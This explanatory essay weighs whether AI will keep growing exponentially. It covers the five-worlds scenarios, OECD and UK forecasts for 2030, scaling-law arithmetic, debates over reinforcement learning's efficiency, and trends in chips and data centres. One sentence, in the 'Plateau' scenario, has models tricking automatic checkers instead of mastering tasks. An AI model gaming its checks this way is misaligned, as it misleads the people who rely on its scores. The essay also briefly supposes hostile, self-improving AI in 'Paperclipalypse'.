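# The scenario in which AI keeps growing exponentially and becomes central to society

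## What the scenario claims and what AI fading would look like

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human thought, such as translating a text, writing a program or proving a theorem. Its abilities have grown quickly since about 2012, and forecasters disagree about how long this will continue. Some expect a fading scenario, in which progress runs out and AI's effect on the world stays smaller than that of the computer or the industrial revolution. Others expect a continued-growth scenario, in which AI capability and use keep multiplying year after year and AI becomes central to the economy and society.

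People who argue about whether AI will keep growing exponentially often mean different things by growth. They may mean the number of chips in data centres, the difficulty of the problems AI can solve, or the share of office work it does. Knowing a little about how AI systems are developed makes it easier to distinguish these meanings.

### How developers build and use a model

Today's leading AI systems are models, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters through training rather than by hand. They run data through the model, measure how far its output is from the output they wanted, and adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times.

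The first stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Predicting the next line of a proof is easier with some understanding of proofs, and models pick up a wide range of abilities this way. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. This suits mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), note that skills gained through reinforcement learning seem to carry over to other kinds of work less readily than skills gained in pretraining. Much of the argument about fading depends on this difference.

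Inference is the use of a finished model. It used to take relatively little computing, but since OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024, developers have had models work through a problem step by step before answering, which takes far more. Computing work is called compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a score. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

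### Five worlds, and the fork that matters here

In April 2023, the theoretical computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak described five possible futures in *Five Worlds of AI*. They borrowed the idea from a 1995 paper in which Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that might follow from the open problems of cryptography. Their scheme is a decision tree that first asks whether AI progress stalls fairly soon. If it does, the result is "AI-Fizzle". If it doesn't, the next question is whether civilisation continues in a form we would recognise. Each answer leads to two possible worlds, one good and one bad.

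Aaronson and Barak compare AI-Fizzle, the scenario in which AI fades, with the history of nuclear power. People were thrilled at first by a seemingly limitless energy source, but decades later most of its potential has not been realized. The comparison is apt because nuclear reactors work. Many observers blame politics rather than physics for the disappointment, and Aaronson and Barak ask whether politics could make AI fade too. They also describe how AI could fade for economic reasons. The data and compute it needs might increase so steeply with performance and reliability that people remain more dependable and energy-efficient for most jobs. AI would then raise productivity and take over some jobs without making this "the century of AI".

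LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI, counts AI as having fizzled if its impact is smaller than that of the industrial or computer revolution. In practice the line is blurry, because a future that falls short of 2023's expectations could still bring large changes. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk from February 2024, Aaronson described the most conservative future as one in which GPT-4's successors keep improving but nobody manages to turn them into stable autonomous agents, meaning systems that pursue goals in the world on their own. He thought even that might change life as much as the internet did.

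If AI progress does not stall and civilisation recognisably continues, the good outcome is "Futurama". AI there does many experts' tasks at a small fraction of the cost, passes for human in conversation and proves hard theorems, but people still use it as a tool and get used to it, much as they got used to losing at chess. The bad outcome is "AI-Dystopia", with mass surveillance, heavy job losses and a tiny elite that collects the gains. The two scenarios assume equally capable machines and differ in who controls them and for what purpose, so a forecast of capability cannot distinguish between them. Aaronson and Barak add that people living in the same future might disagree about which of the two it is.

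In the remaining worlds, "Singularia" and "Paperclipalypse", AI breaks out of the pattern in which more capability requires ever more data and compute. It no longer needs human data, or hardware and energy that humans provide, and it improves itself at an ever-increasing pace. The AI in Singularia is benevolent, while in Paperclipalypse it is hostile or indifferent to people, and humanity dies out. Continued growth as most forecasters describe it belongs with Futurama and AI-Dystopia, because it depends on people to supply things such as chips, electricity, money and permission. AI that speeds up AI research could move the world from either of those scenarios towards Singularia.

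One of the markers in the essay has since been far exceeded. In early 2024 Aaronson joked in his talk that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was still open, and he noted that GPT-4 struggled with the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised form of the hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the length of the computer-checkable version as 17.4 million lines. The proof shows that AI can prove hard theorems, but it does not settle whether AI will also bring a revolution on the scale of the industrial one.

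One reader, in the forum discussion under *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak*, objected that the scheme sorts outcomes rather than the conditions that lead to them, so two worlds that differ only in one person's decision could fall into opposite categories. That seems right. Impagliazzo's worlds correspond to mathematical conjectures, and exactly one of them has been true all along. Aaronson and Barak concede that their worlds mix mathematics with engineering, law and politics, and that humanity could move from one to another. The names are a handy vocabulary, but we need measurable quantities to tell which way things are heading.

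### The arithmetic of doubling

Most of those quantities have been growing exponentially, which means they multiply by the same factor in each equal period. Something that multiplies by 2.5 each year goes from 1 to 2.5, then 6.25, 15.6, 39 and 98. The fifth year adds more than the first four combined, which is one reason people often notice exponential growth late.

A convenient way to state the speed is the doubling time. In years, it equals the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor:

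doubling time = ln 2 / ln (yearly factor)

A quantity that grows by a factor of 2.5 each year doubles in ln 2 / ln 2.5 = 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.76 years, or about every nine months. Hobbs and colleagues report that the compute used to train frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, which means it has doubled in under six months. Over five years, doubling every nine months gives about a hundredfold increase, compared with about a thousandfold for doubling every six months.

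Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time itself shrinks. One example is the length of task that AI can complete, which the nonprofit METR measures by the time a skilled person would need. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that this length doubled around every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025 up to August. Those rates multiply the length by roughly 3.3, 3.9 and 6.5 per year.

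Such a curve reaches infinity in a finite time. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes nine-tenths as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months, or just under six years. No real quantity can become infinite, so a trend of this shape has to bend eventually. Ordinary exponential growth usually bends too, into an S-curve that levels off at some ceiling, and the early part of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth.

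### The official versions

Two public bodies have each published a set of scenarios for 2030 that differ in how much AI progress slows, if at all. Neither set is a statement of policy.

Hobbs and colleagues, writing for the OECD in February 2026, describe four trajectories. If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 resemble those of 2025. They handle short, clearly defined tasks, invent facts often enough to need checking, and need detailed instructions from people. If progress slows, AI is a useful assistant that completes well-defined jobs of hours or days, while people review the important decisions. If progress continues, AI does computer-based professional work that would take a person about a month, with people setting the direction and the limits. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people in cognitive work in general and pursues broad strategic goals that it can revise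 as circumstances change, although robots still mostly lag behind human workers.

The OECD team extrapolated METR's measurements to mid-2030. The task lengths below are those that AI would complete more than half the time, and they vary greatly with small changes in the doubling time.

| Trajectory | What happens to task length | Software task in 2030 | Task of operating a computer in 2030 | Historical parallel |
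|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Levels off at twice the 2025 figure | 4 hours | 3 minutes | Speed of passenger aircraft, flat since about 1960 |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 3 hours | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days | Over a month | Moore's law, the steady doubling of chips' computing power |
| Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | Over a month | Over a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

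Passenger planes got faster for thirty years and then stopped at about 500 knots, because drag rises sharply near the speed of sound. Engineers still had talent and money, but this physical limit made higher speeds impractical for carrying passengers. Nobody yet knows whether AI has an equivalent limit.

*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK Government Office for Science in June 2026, describes three trajectories. In the slowest, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. It writes nearly all code and, in fields where results can be checked, completes tasks that would take an experienced person days, but it struggles with open-ended work and does not retain what it learns on the job. In the middle trajectory, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that take a month or longer. In the fastest, it outperforms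 experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and produces decades' worth of scientific breakthroughs in years. The report splits the slow and middle trajectories in two each, according to how society responds, which makes five scenarios.

The two sets of scenarios came out four months apart, and the later set has a higher minimum. The OECD's lowest trajectory is a plateau at about the 2025 level, and its evidence ends in October of that year. The Government Office for Science specifies that even its lowest capability score means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026. Measurements support the higher minimum. METR's figure for software tasks, which the British report quotes, had reached 12 hours by February 2026, three times what the OECD's stalling trajectory allows for 2030. In software, at least, a plateau at the 2025 level is no longer possible, though a plateau at a higher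 level still is.

Hobbs and colleagues also sketch a variant that fits the evidence of 2026 better than their main stalling story. In it, AI becomes very strong at coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, but this strength doesn't spread to other work. Someone who still expects AI to fade could accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and fall back on this variant. Refuting it would require steady gains in work that computers can't check.

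Neither body gives probabilities. The OECD team considered the uncertainty too great, and the Government Office for Science placed likelihoods outside its scope. The nine specialists the OECD team interviewed mostly described a 2030 in line with slowing or continuing progress, but all of them found a wide range of outcomes plausible. Omitting probabilities is defensible in a document meant to test policies against surprises, but readers could then treat a stall and a take-off as equally likely, which nobody has argued they are.

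Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work down. This is one of the faster forecasts, but recent forecasts have mostly erred by expecting too little progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. It found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though slightly. This record is short and doesn't rule out a plateau next year, but it is evidence against the common assumption that AI forecasts should be discounted for hype.

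### Three claims that people run together

The continued-growth scenario combines three claims: the inputs to AI, such as compute, data and money, grow exponentially; AI's capability keeps rising; and society reorganises itself around AI. Each claim can be true while the next is false, but people who defend the scenario often give evidence for one and conclude another.

Inputs can grow without much gain in capability. In the "Plateau" story of CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, AI progress slows long before companies run out of room to scale. They train models with more than a hundred times the compute of GPT-4, but the supply of good text is exhausted, and in reinforcement learning the models learn to trick the automatic checkers instead of mastering the tasks. In 2027 the leading company takes a risk on a training run five times larger than any public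 one before it. The story has two endings, both with the same inputs. In one, the new model is only slightly better and investors pull out. In the other, it works reliably for long stretches and the boom resumes. The story has fared badly as a prediction, since it has capability levelling off by late 2026, but its logic holds, because growth in chip sales does not show that capability is growing.

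AI capability can rise without society changing to match. The British scenarios show this because each has a score from 1 to 5 on several scales. On the displacement scale, a high score means AI mainly replaces workers instead of assisting them.

| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Displacement of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 |
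| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios have equally capable AI. In Slow Burn, worries about liability, reliability and public acceptance limit its use, and the Government Office for Science suggests that its economic legacy might resemble that of office computing in the 1990s. In Open Frontier, cheap models that anyone can download spread through business, and whole layers of junior staff lose their jobs. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also have equally capable AI, yet unemployment stays stable in one and reaches recession levels in the other. Adoption is even slightly lower in Take-Off than in Transformation Economy, although the AI is far better.

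These scores are judgements, and the authors generally assume that better AI brings wider use. But they warn that capable AI could still be little used if access is scarce or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persist. New technology does tend to spread slowly through firms. When Britain's health department adapted the scenarios for its planning, its staff assumed that AI would become advanced and kept only the three scenarios in which it does. They left open how the health system would deploy it and who would capture the value.

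AI capability could keep improving after growth in compute slows, if researchers find ways to get more out of each chip. Society could change a great deal even if capability stopped improving. In the OECD's stalling trajectory, companies keep building applications for existing models and people keep adopting them. CFG argues that wide use of present-day AI would be enough to change the nature of work.

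## How more computing power makes models better

When researchers train a series of language models, each with more compute than the last, the models' errors fall along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Researchers can fit this curve to small, cheap models and extend it to predict how well a large one will do. These predictions are one reason companies pay for enormous training runs before seeing the results.

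### The formula

The error that scaling laws describe is the pretraining loss. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. As *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens. A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

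Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The term A / N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B / D^b is the extra loss from limited training text. A and B set how large these losses are, while the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Together, these two terms are the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

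Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the compute for a model with N parameters and D tokens of text is roughly C = 6ND. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore train a larger model only by using less text. Under an earlier scaling law, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, and that the large models of the day had been trained on far too little text. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It took the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, and clearly beat it on a wide range of tests. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule of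 thumb.

The rule was sounder than the published constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of a chart in the 2022 paper and fitted the formula again. The original constants turned out to describe the data badly. The paper had printed rounded values, and the fitting software had stopped before it reached the best answer, which one of the paper's lead authors later confirmed. The uncorrected constants even implied about 70 tokens per parameter, in conflict with Chinchilla itself. The corrected formula gives about 20:

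L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

Some of these estimates are imprecise (the standard error on 2085 is about 1,300), but the rule has held up. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that this made no real difference to the ratio. Developers often choose a different ratio. As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, 20 to 1 is best only for minimising loss on a given training budget, and a smaller model trained on much more text costs less to run.

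### What ten times more compute buys

Suppose a developer always splits compute in the best way. Minimising the formula for a given C makes N grow in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)) and D in proportion to C^(a/(a+b)). With those values put back into the formula, both reducible terms shrink at the same rate:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

With the corrected constants, the exponent is 0.348 × 0.366 / (0.348 + 0.366), or about 0.178. Ten times more compute cuts the reducible loss by about 34%, because it multiplies that loss by 10^(−0.178), or 0.66.

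The table starts from Chinchilla and applies that cut repeatedly. The last column converts the loss to the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct next token.

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 0.157 | 1.974 | 13.9% |
| 10 times more | 0.104 | 1.921 | 14.6% |
| 100 times more | 0.069 | 1.886 | 15.2% |
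| 1,000 times more | 0.046 | 1.863 | 15.5% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.817 | 16.2% |

These differences are small and very expensive, but they matter because models learn the easy predictions first, such as common phrases and grammar, and much of what remains depends on facts and reasoning. Still, the formula predicts only loss, so nobody can use it to work out at what point a model will be able to prove a theorem or run a business.

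Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.178), or about 49 times the compute. (The uncorrected constants give 88.) If compute quadruples every year, as it roughly has for frontier models, the halving takes 2.8 years. If companies instead added their current amount of compute each year, it would take 48 years. The continued-growth scenario depends on exponential growth in resources because steady progress along this curve requires it. Better algorithms can replace some of the compute, but each tenfold increase in compute also requires about three times as much text, and the supply of text is finite.

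Both sides of the argument can use this formula. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes how the loss falls along a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. People who expect continued growth point to how predictable the line is, while people who expect growth to fade point to the logarithmic axes. A straight line on such a chart shows diminishing returns, and it continues only as long as somebody keeps paying for the next tenfold increase in computing power.

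### Four ways to spend compute

From 2018 to 2023, developers used most of their compute for larger pretraining runs. OpenAI used roughly 100 times more compute for each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4, a millionfold increase in all. This gave models broad knowledge and fluent language, mostly by applying the same training method at a larger scale.

Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks (those a computer can check) became a second major use of computing power with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Developers had previously used reinforcement learning largely to make chatbots helpful and polite, but now they used it to teach models to reason through mathematics and code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149,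 and reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference.

The same release made longer reasoning at inference worthwhile. An ordinary model gains little from writing more before it answers, while one trained to reason can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to separate the effect of this training from that of longer reasoning in later models. He compared versions of Anthropic's Claude from before and after the training. It helped somewhat at equal length, but much more by letting the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. A hundredfold increase in inference compute commonly raised a model's score on hard reasoning benchmarks from about 20% to 80%.

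Agents became a focus of development in 2025. An agent is a model running in a loop with ordinary software. The model writes a command, the software executes it and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. An agent can search a codebase, run a test, read the error message and try again, so it can finish jobs that can't be done in a single answer. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training gives it access to that knowledge, and the software around it lets it apply what it knows. Agents have also become a reason to do more reinforcement learning. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that the major gains of the preceding months had come from expanding reinforcement learning.

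The four methods build on one another. Reinforcement learning can only reward good attempts that the model sometimes makes, so it needs a capable pretrained model. An agent is little use if its model loses track of the task after ten steps.

### Does a new method arrive whenever an old one slows?

Many people who expect AI to keep growing exponentially believe that more computing power makes models better. The best evidence on this comes from the autumn of 2024, when headlines announced that scaling was dead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that companies were reportedly no longer getting enough from larger pretraining runs. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 after one of the largest runs to date, disappointed many users. Josh You, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI, believes that OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller model from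 Anthropic.

Commentators disagreed about the cause. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) reported that most people blamed a shortage of good text, but noted that the public evidence was equally consistent with good text yielding low returns. GPT-4.5 also probably had little effective reinforcement learning, which makes it a poor test of pretraining alone.

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's index of benchmarks grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came around when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it did better at useful work such as coding and search. OpenAI could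 have applied the same new methods to the larger GPT-4.5, but that would have required many slow and expensive experiments.

The pessimists of 2024 were right that pretraining at OpenAI had slowed, but wrong to conclude that AI would slow with it. The timing doesn't quite fit the optimists' version either. OpenAI had reasoning models on the market in autumn 2024, so researchers must have developed them while pretraining was still the main source of progress. A single overlap like this is also weak evidence for a general rule.

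Pretraining then recovered. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI measured them on some of its own code that it had kept out of training, so they aren't comparable with the losses in the table above. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The newest models are below 0.8, and Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until about February 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.7. A fall from 0.76 to 0.7 would take less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old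 one.

There are reasons not to extend that steep line very far. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during that time, which may have distorted the comparison, and it admits that the test set is small. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though the blog's author doubts this.

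In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user offers a more ordinary explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. This fits what OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said about the model from around the time of the bend. If it is right, the sudden drop reflects OpenAI catching up, and the pace should slow once it has. But a company can only catch up this way if larger and better pretraining runs still improve models.

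Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it has also kept falling. Neither company has published its loss plotted against training compute, a chart that Raschka says he would still love to see. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better methods, or check whether the exponent from 2022 still holds.

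Pretraining also isn't the only source of progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among models anyone can download, capability at equal pretraining loss rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier of such models, with a range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, a stall in either pretraining or the later stages would cut the pace of progress by about half. This is a better argument for continued growth than the hope that new methods will always be found, because it relies only on existing ones.

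### The cheap years of reinforcement learning

Part of the progress since 2024 came from scaling up reinforcement learning, a gain that developers can't repeat. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of training compute, say 1 unit for every 100 used in pretraining, so developers could multiply it many times before the total rose much.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase from the row above |
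|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

Each row has ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before. The early steps add almost nothing to the total cost of training, while the later ones multiply it by nearly ten. xAI suggested in July 2025 that Grok 4 had already reached the third row, where the two kinds of training use equal compute. Ord estimated that November that the industry had multiplied reinforcement learning by something like a million while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. This cheap growth gave progress a one-time boost, so anyone who extends the trend of 2024 and 2025 is partly assuming cheap increases that are no longer available.

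Ord goes further, arguing that reinforcement learning also yields little improvement per unit of compute. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing its scores on AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds about half as much to the score, matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Later results fit this pattern. Across o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score from 26% to 88%, and o3, with ten times o1's reinforcement learning, matched o1's scores using about a third of the tokens.

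He then compared this with pretraining. Other researchers had estimated that 100 times more training compute, about one step in the GPT series, improves a model as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. Doubling the factors of ten again, from three to six, means that reinforcement learning would need 1,000,000 times more compute for the same gain. To do that with Grok 4, xAI would need five data centres for every chip in its current one, and five years of the world's electricity to run them.

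A plausible cause of this inefficiency is that reinforcement learning gives the model much less information than pretraining does. In pretraining, every token of text corrects the model, but in reinforcement learning a model may write tens of thousands of tokens before a checker marks the result right or wrong, which provides at most one bit of information. Ord's earlier essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AIGI, 2025) estimated that this reduces the information gained per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Ord expected perhaps one or two more cheap jumps after GPT-5. After that, he thought most gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model.

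The fullest reply is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but doubts the figure of 10,000. Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts where OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of its costs. In experiments at a much smaller scale, one newer training method had more than twice the slope of a common older one.

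If a better algorithm doubled the slope, Ord's factor of 10,000 would fall to 100, and his factor of a million would fall to 1,000. These increases would no longer be absurdly large, but reinforcement learning would still need more compute than pretraining for the same improvement. If both kinds of training started with equal compute, 1,000 times more reinforcement learning would multiply the total by about 500, while pretraining would achieve the same improvement with a factor of 100.

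Epoch AI's other objection is that the cost of long reasoning falls quickly for any fixed level of ability. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the total cost. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Benchmarks may exaggerate the decline, since small models trained to imitate large ones do better on tests than in messy work. The hardest tasks at any given time also remain expensive, so falling prices do more to spread AI than to advance the most capable models.

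Ord's forecast also assumed that pretraining had stalled, leaving only longer reasoning to scale. OpenAI's losses since early 2026 are evidence against that assumption, unless he is right that they are an artefact. His forecast is also now hard to test, because the models released since then combine better pretraining with more reinforcement learning, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed without the companies' training curves.

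## Chips, data centres and electricity

Larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and agents all use computing power, so the continued-growth scenario needs its supply to keep multiplying. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Part of this growth came from making more and better chips, which can continue, but the rest came from giving AI a bigger share of the chips and running them for longer, which can't continue indefinitely.

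### Where the growth comes from

The compute in a training run is roughly the product of six quantities:

training compute = W × a × p × d × r × T

W is the number of advanced chips the world makes, a is the share of them made for AI, and p is the computing power of each chip. A developer controls a share d of the AI chips and uses a share r of those for one run, which lasts for time T. This is simplified, since chips last for years and rarely run at full speed. W and p can keep growing, but the shares a, d and r can't exceed 100%, and T has a practical limit.

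An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and manufacturers join them in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12% of the world's advanced logic in 2025, but over 90% of its advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. AI's share of logic could therefore grow about eightfold at most, and only if none went to other products such as phones and laptops, while its share of packaging and memory can hardly grow at all.

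The leading developers also have some room to take a larger share of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of it at the end of 2025. With the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the total was probably still under half. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them and both grow at OpenAI's pace, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the world's supply.

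A developer can also move chips from other work into training. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, estimated that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one to two years, even if the developer's total compute grew more slowly.

Training runs have a maximum useful length because a longer run with the same finishing date has to start earlier, with worse chips and algorithms. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing, and better algorithms make each unit of computing about three times as useful. A developer who waits a year therefore gets about 4.05 times as much useful computing per dollar. For a fixed finishing date, the useful computing in a run of T years is proportional to T × e^(−gT), where g = ln 4.05, or 1.40. This is largest when T = 1/g, which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch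 AI finds that training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020 and should reach this limit around 2027. Once runs stop lengthening, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

Part of the growth in performance per chip comes from a source that is nearly exhausted. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), performance per chip has grown about 1.6 times a year since 2015, partly because developers learned to use less precise numbers. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and the usual format has shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go further. Over ten years, growth of 1.6 times a year multiplies performance by about 110. If three halvings, from 32 bits to 4, supplied a factor of eight, other improvements added about 30% a year.

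### Four growth rates that measure different things

To add up different chips, researchers convert them to H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. They divide each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts one Google TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The growth rates below are Epoch AI's estimates, based on company accounts, satellite images, permits and press reports, so any errors in its methods would affect all of them.

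| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Record computing power in one data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023 to 2025 | About 4 times | 6 months |
| World capacity for running agents, latest year | 4.6 times | 5 to 6 months |

Chip sales are the best guide to the world's supply. They grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy the H100 after ChatGPT came out, and have grown more slowly since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation. If performance per chip accounts for a factor of 1.6 in the 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power, the number of chips has grown by about 56% a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports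 that shipments of Google's chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

The record computing capacity of a single data centre has grown faster than chip sales because companies have been concentrating chips at a few enormous sites. Colossus 1, which xAI built in Memphis, had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. Its successor Colossus 2, now the largest, was due to reach 1.1 million in July 2026. Epoch AI fitted this trend to only ten records, and its estimate of annual growth ranges from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold after allowing for errors in the data. It expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when two sites of about 3.5 million or more should bring the record back to the trend.

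OpenAI's computing power grew even faster because the company was taking a larger share of the world's chips. It tripled the electrical capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, and because its chips also became more efficient, its computing power grew about fourfold each year.

Capacity for running agents grew fastest because it depends on memory speed as well as arithmetic. To produce each token, a model must move a large amount of data through the chip's memory, including a record of the text so far, and an agent's text gets very long. Memory speed can therefore matter more than the number of operations per second. The 4.6 figure comes from a measure, described in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, that also counts memory and the links between chips. By the ordinary measure, computing capacity grew 2.6 times in the same year. The higher figure is good evidence that people can use agents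 more, but it doesn't mean that training compute is growing that fast.

### Factories, machines and memory

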